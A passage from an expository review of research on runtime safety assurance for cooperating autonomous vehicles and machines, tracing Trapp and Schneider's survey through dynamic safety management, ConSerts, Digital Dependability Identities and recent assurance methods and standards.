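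Their roadmap begins with industry's most urgent need, open systems whose individual machines adapt only in anticipated ways. Engineers would assure these with existing development-time methods and runtime safety certificates, and would also have to verify the mechanism that combines the certificates. Trapp and Schneider thought assessors were very likely to accept this, partly because ISO 26262 already covers software with many configurations and parameters. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a rule for assuring many configurations does not by itself allow a car to choose among them while moving.

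The next stage adds safety cases at runtime, for systems that adapt to unanticipated situations or combine individual software components. As in Trapp's modest first version, the system could choose between prepared arguments and run predefined checks. Trapp and Schneider suggest defending these checks to assessors by comparing them with built-in tests, an established technique.

The roadmap's last stage covers systems that change their own requirements, and it introduces verification models and hazard analysis at runtime together. This leaves a gap for systems whose design changes extensively while their requirements stay the same. Under the survey's own classification, such systems may need new tests, but the roadmap provides only a safety case with predefined checks for them.

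Trapp and Schneider did not expect authorities to accept the last stage in the near future. They still recommended starting research on it early, because acceptance would require a long record of experience and empirical evidence. They did not explain how to build that record before an authority allows such a system to operate. One way would be to let a machine analyse hazards without acting on the results, while engineers compare its findings with their own. Fenn and colleagues' consortium had taken a similar precaution by building its modular safety case alongside the conventional one.

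## From the survey to dynamic safety management

Trapp and Schneider kept working on safety models at runtime after 2014, first together at Fraunhofer IESE and later at separate institutes. They kept most of the survey's classification. In the survey, machines had to do some of their own safety assurance because nobody could analyse unknown partners in advance. The later work also used runtime assurance to improve performance, since a machine that can assess its current safety can drive faster or keep closer to its neighbours than one designed for the worst case.

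### B-Space and the levels of safety intelligence

In their 2018 article *B-space*, Schneider and Trapp cite the survey, along with two of their other papers, for the idea of safety models at runtime. They rank their three classes of model as levels of "safety intelligence", meaning how much safety reasoning engineers hand over to the system. They cite a 2017 paper that Schneider wrote with Eric Armengaud and others for this list, but its names and order match the survey's so closely that the list almost certainly comes from the survey.

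The survey put a full hazard analysis at runtime at the top of its list. Schneider and Trapp now move only parts of that analysis into operation, so that a system can reassess risk as circumstances change. They place "emergent safety" above this, in which the system runs the whole safety procedure by itself, perhaps with the help of artificial intelligence. They call it an "ultimate vision for tomorrow rather than a concrete research goal for today", whereas the survey's roadmap had recommended starting such research early.

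Schneider and Trapp also became more precise about openness. In a closed ecosystem, all machines follow the same rules, and the industry knows at least in outline how they can work together. In farming, for example, the maker of a baler doesn't know which tractor will pull it but does know what tractors and balers do together. In an open ecosystem, machines from different industries cooperate in ways that nobody has considered. Certificates mostly suit closed ecosystems, because engineers can agree on the services and their possible failures beforehand. An unknown kind of cooperation is therefore much harder to deal with than an unknown machine. Schneider and Trapp limited their article to closed ecosystems.

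The B-Space itself is the collection of all the runtime models that describe a group of machines and their interactions. Schneider and Trapp contrast it with the physical world, which they call the A-Space. A digital twin, a model of one machine, would not be enough, because the safety of a group is more than the sum of its members' properties. They sort the models by what they cover, from a single system to a whole industry, and by time scale:

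- Operational models protect a machine within milliseconds.
- Tactical models plan ahead. When cars merge on a motorway, such a model might set the gaps, speeds and merging order for the next 30 to 60 seconds.
- Strategic models collect incidents and unfamiliar situations from the field, and people may take part in deciding what to change.

The strategic models offer another way to deal with hazards that engineers missed. A car could report an unfamiliar situation, and its developers could analyse the hazard and improve the whole fleet. This is slower than hazard analysis at runtime and doesn't help the first car that meets the hazard, but people still make the judgement. Nobody had built a complete B-Space. ConSerts covered only the operational models for a particular joint task.

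Schneider and Trapp also write that their runtime certificates had proved acceptable in industrial applications "involving independent certification bodies". This claim goes further than the survey. They don't name the bodies or the products, so it is unclear whether anyone certified a machine for sale or only assessed a prototype.

### The actual case instead of the worst case

Engineers normally consider a failure in every situation where it could occur and design for the worst of them. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue that this approach would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. A vehicle that has to operate almost anywhere has a very bad worst case. They want the vehicle to consider "the actual case instead of the worst case", a line that Fraunhofer's *Dynamisches Safety-Management für autonome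 Systeme* quotes from their paper.

Trapp, Weiß and Schneider proposed the framework a year earlier, in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (2018). The system monitors itself and its surroundings, and uses safety models at runtime to determine how safe it is. It then plans and makes a change that improves its performance while keeping it safe. Their example is a single car that mainly has to handle surroundings its engineers could not fully predict, whereas the survey's cars had unknown partners.

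Trapp later explained the method in *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), a Fraunhofer blog article. Engineers use parameters that the car can check to describe the conditions in which it may operate. If the car can rule out a situation, it can drop any safety goal that matters only in that situation. It can also recalculate the numbers in a goal. For example, a goal might forbid the car to accelerate at more than *x* metres per second squared for more than *y* seconds. The engineers write formulas for *x* and *y*, and the car evaluates them for the current conditions.

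In slides for a talk, Trapp (2025) gives an example of a hazard for such a model: unintended acceleration of more than 2 metres per second squared for more than one second. Engineers rate the exposure, controllability and severity for a straight, dry country road. On a wet bend, the driver would be less able to correct the car, so a formula might set a lower limit there.

A convoy of two trucks shows how much performance is at stake. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, consider a convoy in which a person drives the leading truck and a computer controls the speed of the one behind. Driving close together reduces air resistance and saves fuel. They take the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for automated driving that Intel and Mobileye published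 in 2017:

d = v₂t + ½at² + (v₂ + at)² / (2b₂) − v₁² / (2b₁)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the leader and the follower, and t is the follower's reaction time. The follower might accelerate at up to a during that time and then brake at b₂ or harder, while the leader brakes at no more than b₁.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both trucks travel at 20 metres per second, the reaction time is half a second and a is 1 metre per second squared. A worst-case design might have to allow for a fully loaded follower braking at only 3 metres per second squared on a wet road and an empty leader braking at 8 on a dry road. The trucks then need a gap of about 55 metres. With known current values of 5 and 6, about 19 metres is enough. Much of the difference comes from combining a wet road for one truck with a dry road for the other, which will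 rarely happen on the same stretch of motorway.

The shorter gap is safe only if the trucks measure their braking ability correctly. If the follower can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 47 metres but has only 19. The worst-case design didn't depend on that measurement. Reich and colleagues still want the system to assume a worst case, but for its current situation rather than for all situations, which leaves room for uncertainty in the measurements.

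### Who decides what is safe enough

In the same 2023 article, Trapp proposed a new way to classify methods of runtime safety assurance. He now sorts them by whether the system is aware of its architecture, its safety requirements or its risks, rather than by the document the system carries. He compares the methods to an iceberg, with the visible change in a system's components and settings as the tip and the reasoning behind the change underwater. He cites the survey as an example of moving established safety models into operation.

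A system with awareness of its architecture can determine which components and settings it may use under which conditions. In Trapp's example, a car enters a cold, foggy valley, and the drop in temperature puts its yaw rate sensor, which measures how fast the car is turning, out of calibration. The car replaces the sensor's reading with an estimate, and the functions that use the estimate adjust to its lower quality. Engineers have analysed the risks and approved the variants beforehand. Trapp suggests describing the variants with contracts, so ConSerts are suitable here.

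Awareness of requirements allows larger changes. Trapp describes a small passenger vehicle in a crowded area. Above 5 kilometres per hour, it stops whenever a pedestrian comes too close. If it still followed that rule after stopping in a crowd, it might never move again. From a standstill it therefore follows a different safety concept, creeping into gaps while monitoring whether people are paying attention and moving aside. The system first selects its safety requirements and then looks for the components and settings that best satisfy them.

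Trapp considers a system aware of risk only if the system itself reasons about whether a risk is acceptable. He finds no existing method that does this, despite names such as "dynamic risk assessment". Dynamic safety management doesn't do it either. "The system does not reason about risk, we reason about risk", he writes, because the car only follows rules that engineers judged to be safe enough. Even a car that calculates the probability of a collision uses a measure that people chose and a limit that people accepted. Trapp concludes that adaptive safety control stops just short of risk awareness, and he thinks this is good.

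By Trapp's standard, the category of hazard analysis at runtime was thus as empty in 2023 as in the survey, but he no longer presented this as a gap to fill. He wanted engineers to keep making the decisions about acceptable risk. His reason resembles the survey's argument from acceptance: the more responsibility people give the system, the less likely they are to be able to show that it is safe.

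Trapp's argument is strongest for deciding what risk to accept, which depends on what society will tolerate. Hazard analysis at runtime also included finding new hazards, and a system could do that without deciding what risk is acceptable. It might notice that cyclists use a farm lane, stop, and wait for an engineer's judgement. Trapp doesn't discuss that possibility. The line between following rules and judging risk also becomes less clear as the rules become more general. Engineers who approve a formula for *x* and *y* haven't looked at every combination of weather, road and speed in which the car will use it.

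### Dynamic risk management

Schneider stayed at Fraunhofer IESE, where a related programme developed alongside Trapp's. *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture* (Feth, Adler and Schneider, 2018), presented at the same conference as the paper on dynamic safety management, describes a design for assessing risk during operation. The 2024 paper by Schneider and colleagues combines such an assessment with ConSerts under the name dynamic risk management. It cites *B-space*, ConSerts and the 2018 paper on dynamic safety management, but not the survey, so the survey's influence on this programme is indirect, through Trapp and Schneider's other work.

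The system repeatedly monitors, analyses, plans and acts, updating its models as it does so. The analysis has two parts. Capability assessment determines what the system can currently do safely, given the condition of its sensors, the weather and the guarantees of its partners. Risk assessment treats the system as a black box and estimates how dangerous a particular failure or manoeuvre would be in the current situation. Risk control uses both results to plan the safest useful behaviour. A machine with a minor fault might continue where the risk is low, whereas a conventional design would have stopped it everywhere.

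To assess risk, the system needs to observe the relevant features of a situation, predict how they will develop and rate the outcome. An early method from the institute rated collisions by severity and controllability but did not account for the road layout, the weather or traffic rules. Its successor, SINADRA, includes them in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. Schneider and colleagues suggest using these risk estimates to adjust the parameters of RSS, because fixed values can make a car drive too cautiously.

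They also propose a solution for Trapp's crossroads, where no car was in charge. One system would organise each joint manoeuvre and take responsibility for its safety until it ended, as the baler's application does on a farm. A car might belong to several of these temporary hierarchies at once. Somebody must then be able to check the safety of the whole manoeuvre, which equal partners could not do. But the cars would need common rules for choosing the organiser, and manufacturers would have to accept responsibility for manoeuvres involving their competitors' cars.

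Schneider and colleagues think engineers can develop ConSerts to a high integrity level with ordinary methods. They are less confident about risk assessment, which may use artificial intelligence, and leave open whether safety measures for AI models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore keep a simple, conventional protective function as the last layer. Ideally, the more intelligent layers prevent danger so well that the last one rarely has to act. This design limits the gain in performance, however. If the last layer has to protect people by itself, its designers must still make conservative assumptions, and it will sometimes stop a vehicle that the other layers would have allowed to continue.

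They describe risk assessment as a partly dynamic hazard and risk analysis. By the survey's definition, it covers reassessing known hazards but not discovering new ones. Schneider and colleagues list identifying the relevant risk factors as an unsolved problem.

### What has filled the gaps

ConSerts already met much of the need for certificates that machines can evaluate, but engineers had no systematic way to derive a ConSert from their other safety documents. Reich and colleagues addressed this with the Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a modular package of linked models for a system or component. It contains claims about the system's guarantees, the evidence for those claims, and the system's demands on other systems. In the truck example, the engineers start with the goal that the trucks always keep a safe distance, and they rate this goal at integrity level D. Because the distance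 is between two trucks, they define the goal for the pair and then divide it into requirements for the leader and the follower.

In *B-space*, Schneider and Trapp present DDIs as an example of safety cases at runtime. This description fits the full package, which contains the argument. But Reich and colleagues put only a reduced version into operation, which for safety is a ConSert, so the running trucks don't have the whole argument. A later European project developed executable DDIs for groups of robots. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, these DDIs include hazards, their causes and possible corrective actions.

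Cooperation between different makes of automated car is still at the research stage. *CoSafe* (2026) presents a method for it and tests it with seven driving systems, including two that use large language models to drive or negotiate. According to the paper, four of the seven had no other known publicly available framework for safety assurance.

Safety cases at runtime have attracted the most work. ENTRUST, which Radu Calinescu and colleagues published in 2018, combines verification before and during operation to keep an assurance case up to date while a system reconfigures itself. Schneider and Trapp note that it deals with single systems, and suggest using it to update the certificates that a system presents to others. The survey's modular framework divides the work in the same way.

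More recent methods deal with the notation and the evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a prototype that stores safety arguments and operating conditions in a form that software can query and check for contradictions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes one method that adjusts the confidence in each claim during operation and another that uses counts of operational events to revise the engineers' original probabilities. These methods connect runtime results to an argument, as Trapp and Schneider had asked, although revising confidence in a claim is easier than finding a new argument for it.

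The connection is still far from routine. According to *CUBICS* (2026), most runtime monitors report only whether the system has violated a constraint, and they usually can't pass their evidence on through a modular argument. ConSerts share the first limit, since their evidence is also yes-or-no. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that runtime methods generally have only weak links to the verification engineers did during development.

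Trapp's thesis added one class, in which systems repeat a safety analysis in operation. Trapp thought this was practical when the members of a group change, because fault trees are already formal models and the systems could join them together. The systems could then check that every possible failure has a suitable countermeasure. A watchdog timer, for example, detects a signal that arrives too late but not one with the wrong value. Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues developed a similar idea in *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (2019), which combines analyses from development with evidence from operation and recommends actions that keep the system close to a safe state. They illustrated it with an abstract convoy, so it remained a concept.

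Progress on verification models at runtime is harder to find. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) reviews several methods for checking adaptive systems in operation. One of them, Lotus@Runtime, updates the probabilities in a model of the system and sends a warning if the model no longer satisfies a required property. Another compares the behaviour of a network of body sensors with formal requirements, but a person still coordinates the monitoring, analysis and planning. Both methods check new behaviour against existing requirements, but neither creates a suitable new test or decides what counts as a pass.

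The closest work to runtime hazard analysis reassesses risk. Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) present a method that uses learning algorithms and lets severity and controllability ratings change with the environment and as knowledge of the risks grows. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) observes that designers traditionally estimate risk before operation, and argues that adaptive systems should also consider it whenever they make a decision. It describes one method that resolves obstacles to a system's goals during operation. No method has been found that lets a safety-critical system discover a hazard its engineers missed and then set and justify a new safety goal.

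No certified product that relies on a safety model at runtime has appeared. Fraunhofer IKS's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* offers companies help with safety cases that use runtime evidence and adjust their arguments. This indicates commercial interest, but not approval by an authority.

Standards have changed a little. According to Schneider and colleagues, the German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61, on trustworthy autonomous systems, refers to DDIs. VDE released one of the rule's newer parts, *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems*, in July 2025. A reference in a technical rule makes DDIs easier to defend to an assessor, but the assessor doesn't have to accept them. Adler (2020) reported that this rule and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, both build on assurance cases. He added that it was still unclear how to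 certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage the risks. Dynamic safety management depends on that ability. Two Fraunhofer institutes and the University of York have since begun a joint project on the problem, and idw, a German science news service, reports that they intend its results to go into future standards.
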